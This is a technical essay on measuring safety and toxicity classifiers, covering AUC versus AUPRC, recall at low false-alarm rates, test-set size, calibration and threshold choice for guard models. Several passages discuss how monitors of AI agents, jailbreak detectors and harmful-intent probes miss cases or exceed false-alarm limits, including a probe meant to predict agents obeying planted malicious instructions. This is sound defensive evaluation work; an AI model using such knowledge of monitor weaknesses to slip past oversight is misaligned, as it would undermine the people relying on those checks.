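Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, judged 32 measures by two standards. A measure should have its best expected value when a model outputs the true probabilities. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or weigh errors by their consequences. F1 was the only measure to fail both. The paper is about medicine, but neither standard is specific to that field.

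### A high AUC with a low F1

A classifier can have a high AUC and a much lower F1. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.984 and an F1 of 0.587 for a classifier trained on Jigsaw data. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DistilBERT, decides separately on six labels, including obscenity, insult and threat, and the scores are averages over those labels. Average recall was only 0.515, so for a typical label the classifier missed about half of the positives.

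The test set has about 185,000 comments, of which 8,909, or 4.8 percent, are toxic. Each specific kind of toxicity covers only some of those, so most of the labels are rarer still. (The paper describes the data as Wikipedia comments, but with about 1.85 million comments in total it is much closer in size to Civil Comments.)

An AUC of 0.984 and an average F1 of 0.587 can both be correct. In the model with normally distributed scores, the best threshold for a classifier with that AUC gives an F1 of about 0.78 at a prevalence of 4.8 percent, 0.64 at 1 percent and 0.42 at 0.1 percent. We would expect an average of about 0.587 if several of the labels apply to 1 percent of comments or fewer.

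Bespalov and colleagues also trained a version that only decides whether a comment is toxic. Its AUC is lower, at 0.971, but its F1 is much higher, at 0.823, partly because toxic comments as a whole are more common than any one kind. The averaging probably also raises the F1. The paper calls these results macro-averages too, which for a yes-or-no classifier usually means averaging the F1 for toxic comments with the F1 for benign ones. With so few toxic comments, the benign F1 would be about 0.98, so the toxic F1 would be about 0.66.

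### The precision-recall curve

Like the ROC curve, the precision-recall curve covers every threshold, but it plots precision against recall. Researchers often estimate the area under it, the AUPRC, by average precision, which they calculate by setting the threshold at each positive example's score in turn and averaging the precision values.

In the earlier example with seven texts, the three toxic texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and one benign text scores 0.7. Precision at the three toxic scores is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so average precision is 0.81. If we replace each benign text with 100 copies, precision at those scores becomes 1, 2/102 and 3/103, and average precision falls to 0.35. AUC is 0.83 in both cases.

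A random classifier has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, the share of examples that are positive (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). An AUPRC of 0.50 is therefore no better than chance on a balanced benchmark, but far better than chance at 1 percent prevalence. Hermary and colleagues mention an image benchmark with 90 percent positives, where random guessing scores 0.90.

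Random predictions have an average AUC of 0.5 whatever the class ratio. But when Hermary and colleagues scored random predictions repeatedly, AUC varied more than the other measures at extreme class ratios, and a lucky run could reach about 0.75. When a test set has very few positives, AUC depends on where those few texts happen to rank.

The precision-recall curve is also easy to draw wrongly, because precision doesn't change linearly with recall and its points can't be joined with straight lines as they can on an ROC curve. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. At one threshold the classifier catches 5 positives with 5 false alarms, and at a lower one it catches 10 with 30. At a recall of 0.40, a straight line between these points gives a precision of 0.35, but the correct value is 0.29.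 In an extreme case with a single measured point, straight lines gave an AUPRC of 0.50 where the correct value was 0.031.

This matters less when a test set produces many closely spaced points. But guard models may give most texts a probability very close to 0 or 1, which can leave wide gaps between points. Chu and colleagues computed AUPRC from the probability of the first word and joined the points with straight lines, so their value of 0.970 could be slightly too high.

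### The dispute over AUPRC

Davis and Goadrich recommend precision-recall curves when one class is much larger than the other. They argue that ROC curves can look too optimistic in that case, because even a large increase in false positives barely changes the false-positive rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier add that readers tend to take a low false-positive rate to mean that the classifier's flags are reliable, whereas precision directly measures the share of flags that are correct. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still warns that AUC can be deceptive under severe imbalance.

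For a given test set, the ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information. Davis and Goadrich prove that each point on one corresponds to a point on the other wherever recall is above zero. They also prove that if one classifier's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either. AUC and AUPRC can therefore rank two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' ROC curves cross.

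When two curves cross, AUC and AUPRC can disagree sharply about which classifier is better. In a second example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, Davis and Goadrich compare a classifier with an AUC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514 to another with an AUC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first has the higher AUPRC because it ranks over half of the positives very high.

Classifiers A and B from the discussion of AUC both have an AUC of 0.80, but A separates toxic from non-toxic text best among the highest scores and B among the lowest. At 1 percent prevalence, A's AUPRC is 0.61 and B's is 0.025. On balanced data the values are 0.86 and 0.71, so B's weakness is much less visible.

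Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that AUC is not inflated. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on datasets of 10,000 items, with 1, 10 or 50 percent positives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's AUC stayed the same at every share of positives, and the ranking of the three was stable, but AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the random baseline from AUPRC or dividing by it didn't remove the effect, because the size of the change depends on the classifier. AUPRC is therefore a poor measure for comparing results between benchmarks with different shares of positives.

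Van Calster and colleagues likewise see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They think AUPRC is usually lower than AUC when classes are imbalanced because it measures something else, not because AUC overstates performance.

AUC doesn't overstate how well a classifier ranks texts, but people misread it when they take 0.98 to mean that 98 percent of flags are right. AUPRC reflects precision, but only at the benchmark's share of positives, so a value from a balanced set is a poor guide to precision when 1 percent of texts are toxic.

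McDermott and colleagues show exactly how the two areas differ. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, and let P(S > t) be the share of all texts that score above t, which they call the firing rate. Their first theorem states:

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / P(S > t)]

E is the average over positives, and the first line is the average described earlier. The second line follows from Bayes' rule, because precision is 1 minus the share of flagged texts that are benign, and that share is (1 − π) × FPR(t) / P(S > t). AUPRC divides each false-positive rate by the firing rate, P(S > t), before averaging, so the same false-positive rate counts 100 times as much at a threshold that flags one text in 1,000 as at one that flags one in ten.

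For example, suppose a classifier ranks four texts, from highest score to lowest, as benign, toxic, benign, toxic. AUC is 0.25 and average precision is 0.50. Swapping the top two raises AUC to 0.50 and average precision to 0.75. Swapping the bottom two instead also raises AUC to 0.50, but raises average precision only to 0.58. The second theorem proves that, at any prevalence, correcting a mistake among high scores improves AUPRC more than correcting one among low scores. So the rarity of positives alone is not a reason to prefer AUPRC.

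AUPRC's extra weight on high scores can also favor groups with more positives. The third theorem considers two groups, one of which has calibrated scores and few positives. As positives in that group become rarer, the single correction that would raise AUPRC most is almost certainly in the other group. In a simulation with 5 percent positives in one group and 1 percent in the other, selecting models by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly in the first group, and in a more realistic version of the simulation the ranking in the second group got worse. Selecting by AUC improved the ranking in both groups. On four real datasets, the effect was mild overall and the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence, but the effect grew as the difference in prevalence increased. A team that used AUPRC to choose one classifier for several forums could end up with one that works best on the most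 toxic forum.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC is better than AUC under class imbalance. 167 of them cited no source for this. The most common citation was a paper by Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve under imbalance but never say that the area under it should replace AUC.

### Which measure suits a gate

The choice between AUC and AUPRC depends on what the gate does with a flagged message. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern. When misses are worse, they recommend AUC, because the user will set a low threshold and ranking mistakes among the highest scores won't change which positives get through.

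For a classifier that blocks messages without further review, AUPRC is usually the better of the two metrics, since the benign texts with the highest scores are the ones it will wrongly block. The test set should have the same prevalence of toxic text as the service's traffic, or the team should weight the benign texts to match it. The team should also check each group of users separately. For a first stage that passes suspicious messages to a slower model, AUPRC can be a poor guide. A has a much higher AUPRC than B, although B may suit that job better.

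AUPRC still averages over thresholds that the operator won't use. It gives equal weight to every level of recall, so for a gate that must catch at least 90 percent of violations, nine tenths of the weight goes to thresholds that catch too few. Once the operator has chosen a threshold, the TPR and FPR at that threshold are more useful than the area under either curve, and the operator can use them with Bayes' rule to calculate precision at any expected prevalence.

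## Recall when few false alarms are allowed

A classifier that blocks messages without review usually needs a false-positive rate near or below 1 percent, because almost every message it checks is benign. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reasoning's Razor* that wrongly flagging 10 percent of benign queries would degrade a service for millions of people and could drive them away.

According to *next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic counted even a much lower rate as a drawback. Its earlier gate raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean about 3,800 extra refusals a day on the million-message service. The newer gate that Cunningham and colleagues built flags only 0.05 percent of production traffic.

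False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a gate checks n harmless messages at a false-positive rate of p, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this formula to show that a false alarm rate that is tolerable per message can be intolerable per task. Over 20 messages, a rate of 1 percent interrupts 18 percent of harmless conversations, and a rate of 0.05 percent interrupts 1 percent. Real false alarms cluster in certain conversations, so fewer people would be interrupted, but some of them would be interrupted repeatedly.

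### Measures for the low end of the ROC curve

The simplest measure is the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, often written TPR@FPR=1% when the limit is 1 percent. Researchers set the threshold so that at most 1 percent of benign texts score above it, then report the share of toxic texts that do. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports the true-positive rate at limits of 1, 5 and 10 percent. An operator with the same limit needs this number, but it doesn't measure recall at other limits.

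Partial AUC averages recall over every false-positive rate up to a limit α:

pAUC = (1/α) ∫₀^α TPR(x) dx

Here TPR(x) is the recall at a false-positive rate of x. Some researchers report the area without dividing by α. The average mostly reflects the higher false-positive rates in the range. With a limit of 10 percent, for example, rates between 1 and 10 percent get nine tenths of the weight.

A two-way version counts only the part of the area where recall is also above a chosen minimum. Thorat and Caines (2025) use it in *DACTYL* to compare detectors of AI-written text because they find it far less optimistic than other measures and better at separating the detectors. In either version, if two classifiers' ROC curves cross near the false-alarm limit, a small change in that limit can reverse their ranking.

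Log-scaled AUC puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic axis, usually from 0.001 to 0.1, so the stretch from 0.1 to 1 percent gets as much weight as the stretch from 1 to 10 percent:

logAUC = ½ ∫₋₃⁻¹ TPR(10ᵘ) du

The variable u is the base-10 logarithm of the false-positive rate. The axis is two units long, so the factor of ½ gives a perfect classifier a score of 1.

The measure comes from virtual drug screening, where software ranks large numbers of molecules and only the top of the list matters. *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025) credits it to a 2010 paper by Mysinger and Shoichet and reports that random guessing scores about 0.0215. *WelQrate* (2024), a drug-discovery benchmark, uses an area under a curve because the threshold isn't known in advance.

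The log-scaled AUC of random guessing depends on where the false positive rate axis starts and ends, which *Enrichment Score* (2022) criticises as unintuitive. On an axis that ends at 1, random guessing scores 0.145 if the axis starts at 0.001 and 0.109 if it starts at 0.0001. Log-scaled AUC values are therefore comparable only if they use the same range.

Classifiers A and B from the discussion of AUC show what these measures add. A scores 60 percent of toxic texts above every benign text, while B is good only at clearing benign texts:

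| Measure | A | B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 0.60 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| Partial AUC up to 10% FPR | 0.62 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Log-scaled AUC, 0.1% to 10% FPR | 0.61 | 0.054 | 0.0215 |

All three low-end measures separate the classifiers clearly, so the choice between them depends partly on noise. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared jailbreak detectors by log-scaled AUC because they found recall at a single false-positive rate too noisy. An average over a range of false-positive rates is less noisy because one oddly scored benign text shifts only part of the curve. But it combines results at good and bad false-positive limits, and an operator can't convert it into a number of missed violations.

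### A classifier that reasons before it answers

Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested whether reasoning helps a safety classifier at these low false-alarm rates. Each model classified the same texts both directly and after writing out its reasoning. In both cases, the researchers took the score from the model's probabilities for "Safe" and "Unsafe" just before it gave its verdict.

They used three groups of models:

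- a version of Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, that they fine-tuned on GuardReasoner, a dataset of safety labels with written reasoning
- five general language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without safety fine-tuning
- three models built to reason, QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning the researchers switched off for the direct mode

The team used nine safety test sets. Four contained prompts, from ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation set, Aegis and WildGuard. The other five contained chatbot responses, from BeaverTails, HarmBench, SafeRLHF, WildGuard and XSTest. It also ran parallel tests on detecting hallucinations, which are answers that the source documents don't support.

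At its default threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned classifier with reasoning had an average accuracy of 80.6 percent and caught 76.9 percent of the unsafe texts. It also flagged 15.3 percent of the safe ones, which would mean about 151,000 false alarms a day on the million-message service. When the researchers raised the threshold to hold false positives to 1 percent, recall fell to 13.8 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for the classifier without reasoning.

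| Fine-tuned classifier | ToxicChat, with reasoning | ToxicChat, direct | Average, with reasoning | Average, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at default threshold | 92.6% | 86.7% | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUC | 0.945 | 0.972 | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 74.3% | 85.9% | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 58.0% | 77.3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 27.3% | 63.0% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
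| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 7.2% | 40.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Someone who chose between the modes by accuracy would choose reasoning, which has lower recall when few false alarms are allowed. AUC favors the direct mode, but only by 0.027 on ToxicChat, even though the direct mode's recall at a 1 percent false positive rate is more than twice as high. The model with normally distributed scores predicts a recall of 65 percent for the direct mode, close to the real figure, and 47 percent with reasoning, where the real figure is 27 percent. So reasoning reduced recall at low false positive rates more than its AUC suggests.

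The models built to reason also had lower average recall with reasoning than without it. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, QwQ-32B's recall was 8.1 percent with reasoning and 31.7 percent without it. K2-Think's was 16.1 percent with reasoning and 39.8 percent without, and the DeepSeek model's was 22.3 percent with and 39.9 percent without. But the gap was only about two points for Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning, and on Aegis, K2-Think did better with reasoning.

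### Why reasoning hurts at the low end

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when its verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, its scores were more moderate, and its wrong verdicts tended to be less certain.

To see how this happens, they stopped the reasoning after each token and read the score. In one example, the model initially gave a safe ToxicChat prompt a 9 percent probability of being unsafe, which rose to 99 percent as the reasoning went on. The average score of the false positives also rose steadily during reasoning. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average covers only texts that the model ended up flagging, whose scores had to finish high.

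When some safe texts score as high as clearly unsafe ones, the threshold has to go above their scores to keep false alarms low, and the classifier then misses many unsafe texts too. Extreme scores alone don't cause this, because the ROC curve depends only on the order of the texts.

Recall was lower when the model stated its confidence as a number than when the researchers used token probabilities with the same prompt. For QwQ-32B at a 1 percent false alarm rate, average recall fell from 30.6 to 10.0 percent in the direct mode and from 16.8 to 15.5 percent with reasoning. On several test sets, recall from stated confidence was zero. Models tend to give the same few round numbers, and if more than 1 percent of safe texts get the highest one, no threshold can flag unsafe texts without exceeding the 1 percent limit.

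A partial remedy is to run both modes and average the two scores. This worked very well on one hallucination test, where QwQ-32B's recall at 1 percent was 79.2 percent with the average, 70.6 percent with reasoning and 26.6 percent without. The gains on the safety sets were smaller:

| General model, average over safety sets | Reasoning | Direct | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | 78.9% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
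| Qwen2.5-7B, recall at 1% FPR | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy | 81.8% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, recall at 1% FPR | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

When the false alarm rate is limited to 1 percent, averaging is hardly better than leaving out the reasoning, and it takes more computing time. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90 percent certain also helped, raising QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat with reasoning from 21.5 to 40.1 percent, but the direct mode was still better overall.

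Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found that reasoning improved their monitors, which look for dangerous actions by AI agents. They measured this with ordinary AUC, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning helps at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Their tasks and models also differ from those that Chegini and colleagues used. The models in that earlier comparison are no longer recent, and a newer guard model may produce better confidence scores. An operator can check this by measuring recall with and without reasoning at the gate's own false alarm limit.

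### How many benign texts a low rate needs

Suppose a test set has 500 benign texts and the operator wants a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The operator can set the threshold at the sixth-highest benign score, so that five texts score above it. Because the threshold depends on so few texts, a different random sample of 500 would probably give a different one, and 95 percent of the time its true false-positive rate would be between about 0.4 and 2.3 percent. For a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 under the normal model, that range corresponds to a true recall of 38 to 63 percent.

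A test with no false alarms at all also leaves room for doubt. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent benign texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

So zero false alarms in 500 texts shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.6 percent. A claim of 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 texts. Gao turns the same calculation around to find the smallest number of benign cases, m, that can certify a limit α with a chance δ of being wrong:

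m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| False-positive limit | Benign cases needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

These counts are minimums. With so few benign texts, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest benign score, so one benign text with an unusually high score can greatly reduce recall. The operator needs about 1,050 benign texts to allow five above the threshold and still certify a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent.

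The cases must also be independent. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten benign cases, because the same wording may set off the classifier every time. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent benign cases, too few to certify even a 10 percent limit on the false-positive rate. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, although the observed rate would have been zero.

Estimating recall also requires enough positive examples. In another experiment, Gao used a probe to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in the material it read. The probe had an AUC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give a 5 percent false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. By the same 3/n rule, its true recall could be as high as 8 percent, which would still be poor.

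Small test sets also affect the comparison by Chegini and colleagues. Their published rates are consistent with an Aegis test set of 232 unsafe prompts and 127 safe ones, so a limit of 1 percent allows one false alarm and a limit of 5 percent allows six. On this set, the fine-tuned classifier's recall at 1 percent was 22.4 percent with reasoning and 53.4 percent without it. At 5 percent, which allows only five more false alarms, the order reversed, and recall was 73.7 percent with reasoning and 61.6 percent without it. The average over nine sets is much firmer evidence. The Aegis figure for 0.1 percent, however, is the recall at zero false alarms, and 127 safe prompts are too few to support a claim about one false alarm in a thousand.

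All these calculations assume that future benign messages resemble the tested ones. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set the thresholds of a monitor for AI agents so that it gave no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. By the 3/n rule, the true false-alarm rates should have been below 1.6 percent. On 192 new replies per model, with different request templates and source formats, the monitor flagged 7.8 percent for one model and 35.9 percent for the other. More calibration texts from the old templates wouldn't have prevented this. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), thresholds set on curated prompts also exceeded their 5 percent false-alarm limit on real-user prompts in 19 of 20 cases.

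### Log-scaled AUC in recent work on monitors

Researchers now report log-scaled AUC for monitors whose ordinary AUC is close to 1. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to catch requests about biological and chemical weapons. Many existing probes flag harmless technical discussions because they react to a few suspicious words. The new probe flags a conversation only when several stretches of the text have high scores.

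On the biology tests, He and colleagues compared it with several others, including a rolling-means probe of the kind that Kramár and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. With Llama 3.1 as the underlying model, the results were:

| Measure | New probe | Rolling-means probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, average of two test sets | 0.982 | 0.958 |
| Log-scaled AUC, with everyday chats as the benign texts | 0.960 | 0.934 |
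| Log-scaled AUC, with biology conversations as the benign texts | 0.683 | 0.196 |

The AUCs differ by 0.024. On the biology conversations, the log-scaled values differ by almost 0.5, and the rolling-means probe catches few harmful requests at false-positive rates low enough for a gate. He and colleagues trained both probes themselves, so these results don't show how well Google's production version works.

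On the chemistry tests, the new probe had an AUC of 0.987 and a log-scaled AUC of 0.817 (standard deviation 0.026). The normal model predicts a log-scaled AUC of about 0.78 for that AUC, so the lower number isn't a sign of a hidden failure. An older sliding-window probe had a log-scaled AUC of 0.789 (standard deviation 0.011). Given these standard deviations, the improvement could be partly luck.

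The choice of benign texts mattered more than the choice between those two probes. With the same 895 harmful requests, the new probe's log-scaled AUC was 0.999 when the benign texts were exam questions and 0.680 when they were chemistry questions from real chatbot users. The second figure is more relevant to an operator whose users include chemists.

Log-scaled AUC is less noisy than recall at a single false alarm rate, but it still needs a large test set. Martin and Roger report 95 percent intervals about 0.02 wide for their test of cyberattack requests and about 0.05 wide for a test based on a dataset of 1,500 examples. A difference of 0.02 between two monitors could easily be due to chance on the second test.

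One of the seven benign sets in the chemistry average has only 50 texts, so a single false alarm gives a false alarm rate of 2 percent. About two thirds of the logarithmic axis lies below that rate, so the one or two highest-scoring texts largely determine the result for that set. The set has the same weight in the average as the set of 895 harmless chemistry questions.

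## From score to decision: calibration and thresholds

To weigh missed violations against false alarms, an operator needs to know how likely a message with a given score is to be toxic. AUC and other ranking measures don't show this because they depend only on the order of the scores. Scores between 0 and 1 can be read as probabilities only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90 percent of messages scored 0.9 are toxic.

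### What a score of 0.9 means

Researchers have interpreted Perspective's scores in incompatible ways. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) takes a score of 0.6 to mean that 6 out of 10 raters called the comment toxic. Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had adjusted the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from raw scores to observed frequencies. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues write in *Toxic Bias* (2023) that the score has no absolute meaning and that researchers usually pick a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7.

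The first two readings differ even when their numbers are the same. Suppose 60 percent of the ratings on a group of comments are "toxic". If the raters split six to four on every comment, blocking any of them is debatable. But if every rater called the same 60 percent of the comments toxic and accepted the rest, blocking the whole group is clearly right for the toxic comments and wrong for the others.

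The other conflict has a simpler explanation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. A score of 0.9 may well have been a correct probability on that dataset, but it is probably too high for most comment sections, where toxic comments are less common.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) compared Perspective scores with human labels on tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election (*Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*). They picked 1,000 tweets with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and five trained annotators labeled them. If the scores had been probabilities, about 500 of the tweets would have been toxic, but the annotators found between 12 and 103. When the label was set by majority vote, a tweet with a score of about 0.7 had a probability of about 0.2 of being toxic. Perspective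 still ranked the tweets fairly well, with an AUC of 0.899.

Uncalibrated scores can distort research as well as moderation. One candidate, Ivan Lewis, received ten tweets that scored above 0.7 but only two above 0.8, so how much abuse he appears to have received depends heavily on an arbitrary cutoff. With calibrated scores, a researcher can add up the probabilities instead of using a cutoff. Fifty tweets that each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic would count as about ten toxic tweets. Adding up the raw scores would greatly exaggerate the abuse.

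The same score can also mean different things in different languages. Nogara and colleagues scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and English machine translations of the same tweets. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Italian tweets translated in the same way kept almost the same scores, which suggests that translation alone doesn't explain the gap. If a platform used a single threshold for both languages, it would remove about four times as many tweets in the original German as in English translation.

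### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it from the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own verdict. A toxicity score of 0.1 is therefore a "benign" verdict with a confidence of 0.9. They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right, and average the gaps:

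ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |share right in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m and n is the total. An invented classifier with 1,000 verdicts shows the calculation:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
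| 0.8–0.9 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Weighting each bin's gap by the bin's share of the verdicts gives an ECE of 0.134. This classifier is overconfident, since in every bin it is right less often than its confidence implies.

A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. If 1 percent of messages are toxic, a classifier that scores every message 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 because toxic and non-toxic messages get the same score.

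ECE can also hide bad scores when toxic text is rare. The gate in the million-message example flags 1.9 percent of messages, and 48 percent of those are toxic. Suppose its classifier gave every flagged message a confidence of 0.95 and were perfectly calibrated on the rest. The flagged scores would be too high by 0.47 on average, yet the ECE would be only 0.019 × 0.47, or about 0.009. An operator should check the high scores separately, because those lead to blocks.

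### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but much worse calibrated. They suggest this is because a network that already classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, and the added confidence isn't justified on new examples.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, works on the log-odds of the score. If p is the score, its log-odds are z = log(p / (1 − p)), and the adjusted score is

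p′ = σ(z / T)

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The temperature T is a single number, which the developer fits on labeled texts that were not part of the training data. A T above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5. With T = 4, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.76, 0.90 becomes 0.63, and 0.50 stays where it is.

Dividing all the log-odds by the same positive number keeps the scores in the same order, so AUC doesn't change. Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 don't change either, but an operator using any other threshold has to adjust it to keep the same verdicts.

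This simple adjustment cut the ECE from 6.6 to 1.8 percent in classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, and from 16.5 to 1.3 percent on one set of photographs. It usually matched or beat methods with many more adjustable numbers.

But temperature scaling can't correct a classifier whose scores are all too high, because it can't move a score across 0.5. No temperature turns Perspective's 0.7 into the 0.2 that Vidgen and colleagues measured. They instead fitted a flexible curve that can move any score up or down. On held-out tweets, this cut the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, from 0.25 to 0.06.

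Most of that improvement probably came from lowering the scores overall. Few of the tweets were toxic, and if the share was 7 percent, giving every tweet a score of 0.07 would also have produced a Brier score of about 0.065.

### Correcting a score for prevalence

If a score was right on data with one prevalence, Bayes' rule gives the probability at another. Let π₀ be the prevalence in the data used for calibration and π the prevalence in the traffic. Then

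new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

On a half-toxic dataset, π₀ / (1 − π₀) is 1 and drops out. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Where 1 percent of messages are toxic, the formula multiplies those odds by 1/99, which gives 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8 percent. The same correction for other scores gives:

| Score, correct on a half-toxic dataset | Probability at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
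|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 21% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |

At 1 percent prevalence, a text needs a score of 0.99 to have a 50 percent chance of being toxic. When about 10 percent of texts are toxic, the formula converts a score of 0.7 to a probability of about 0.2, so the even split could account for the whole gap in the election tweets.

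On the log-odds scale, the correction for 1 percent prevalence subtracts 4.6 from every score. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses the scores instead of shifting them, and both adjustments may be needed. The prevalence correction assumes that each class contains the same kind of text as before, an assumption that often fails on new traffic.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Once the score is a probability, Hand's rule gives the best threshold. With c_FP as the cost of blocking a benign message and c_FN as the cost of allowing a toxic one, the gate should block a message when its probability p of being toxic satisfies

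p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

For a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the scores were calibrated on a half-toxic dataset, the operator has to convert that threshold too. The cutoff s on those scores satisfies

s / (1 − s) = (c_FP / c_FN) × (1 − π) / π

At 1 percent prevalence, the right side is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, so the cutoff is 0.91 and a message scored 0.9 is narrowly allowed. At 10 percent prevalence, the cutoff is 0.47. If an operator skipped the conversion and applied 0.09 to the raw scores at 1 percent prevalence, the filter would block messages with about a one in a thousand chance of being toxic.

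Few operators can say exactly how serious a false alarm is compared with a miss, but they can work out the ratio a threshold implies and check whether it seems reasonable. If Perspective's scores were true probabilities, Coral's default threshold of 0.8 would be right when a false alarm is four times as serious as a miss. If the scores are accurate only for data in which half the comments are toxic, and 1 percent of the actual comments are toxic, the same threshold is right when a miss is about 25 times as serious as a false alarm.

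Another approach is to retrain the classifier on a different mix of toxic and benign texts. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a rule for adjusting the share of benign examples to suit given misclassification costs, but argues that changing the balance has little effect on the classifiers that some standard training methods produce.

An operator with plenty of labeled messages from its own service can skip calibration and choose the threshold whose errors do the least total harm on those messages. Calibration is more useful when labels are scarce, or when prevalence or the harm from each kind of error changes and the operator needs a new threshold without labeling everything again.

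### Where a guard model's score comes from

A guard model writes a word, so the operator has to extract a score from the probabilities behind it. Before writing each token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the higher the logit, the more probable the token. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" and ignore the rest:

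P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

With logits of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the score is 0.88.

Chu and colleagues compute the score from the probability of the word the model wrote. If the word is "unsafe", the score is that probability, and if it is "safe", the score is 1 minus that probability. When other tokens have some probability, this score differs slightly from the one obtained by dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". For example, if the model writes "safe" when "safe" has probability 0.50, "unsafe" 0.45 and all other tokens 0.05, Chu and colleagues' method gives 0.50 and the division gives 0.47.

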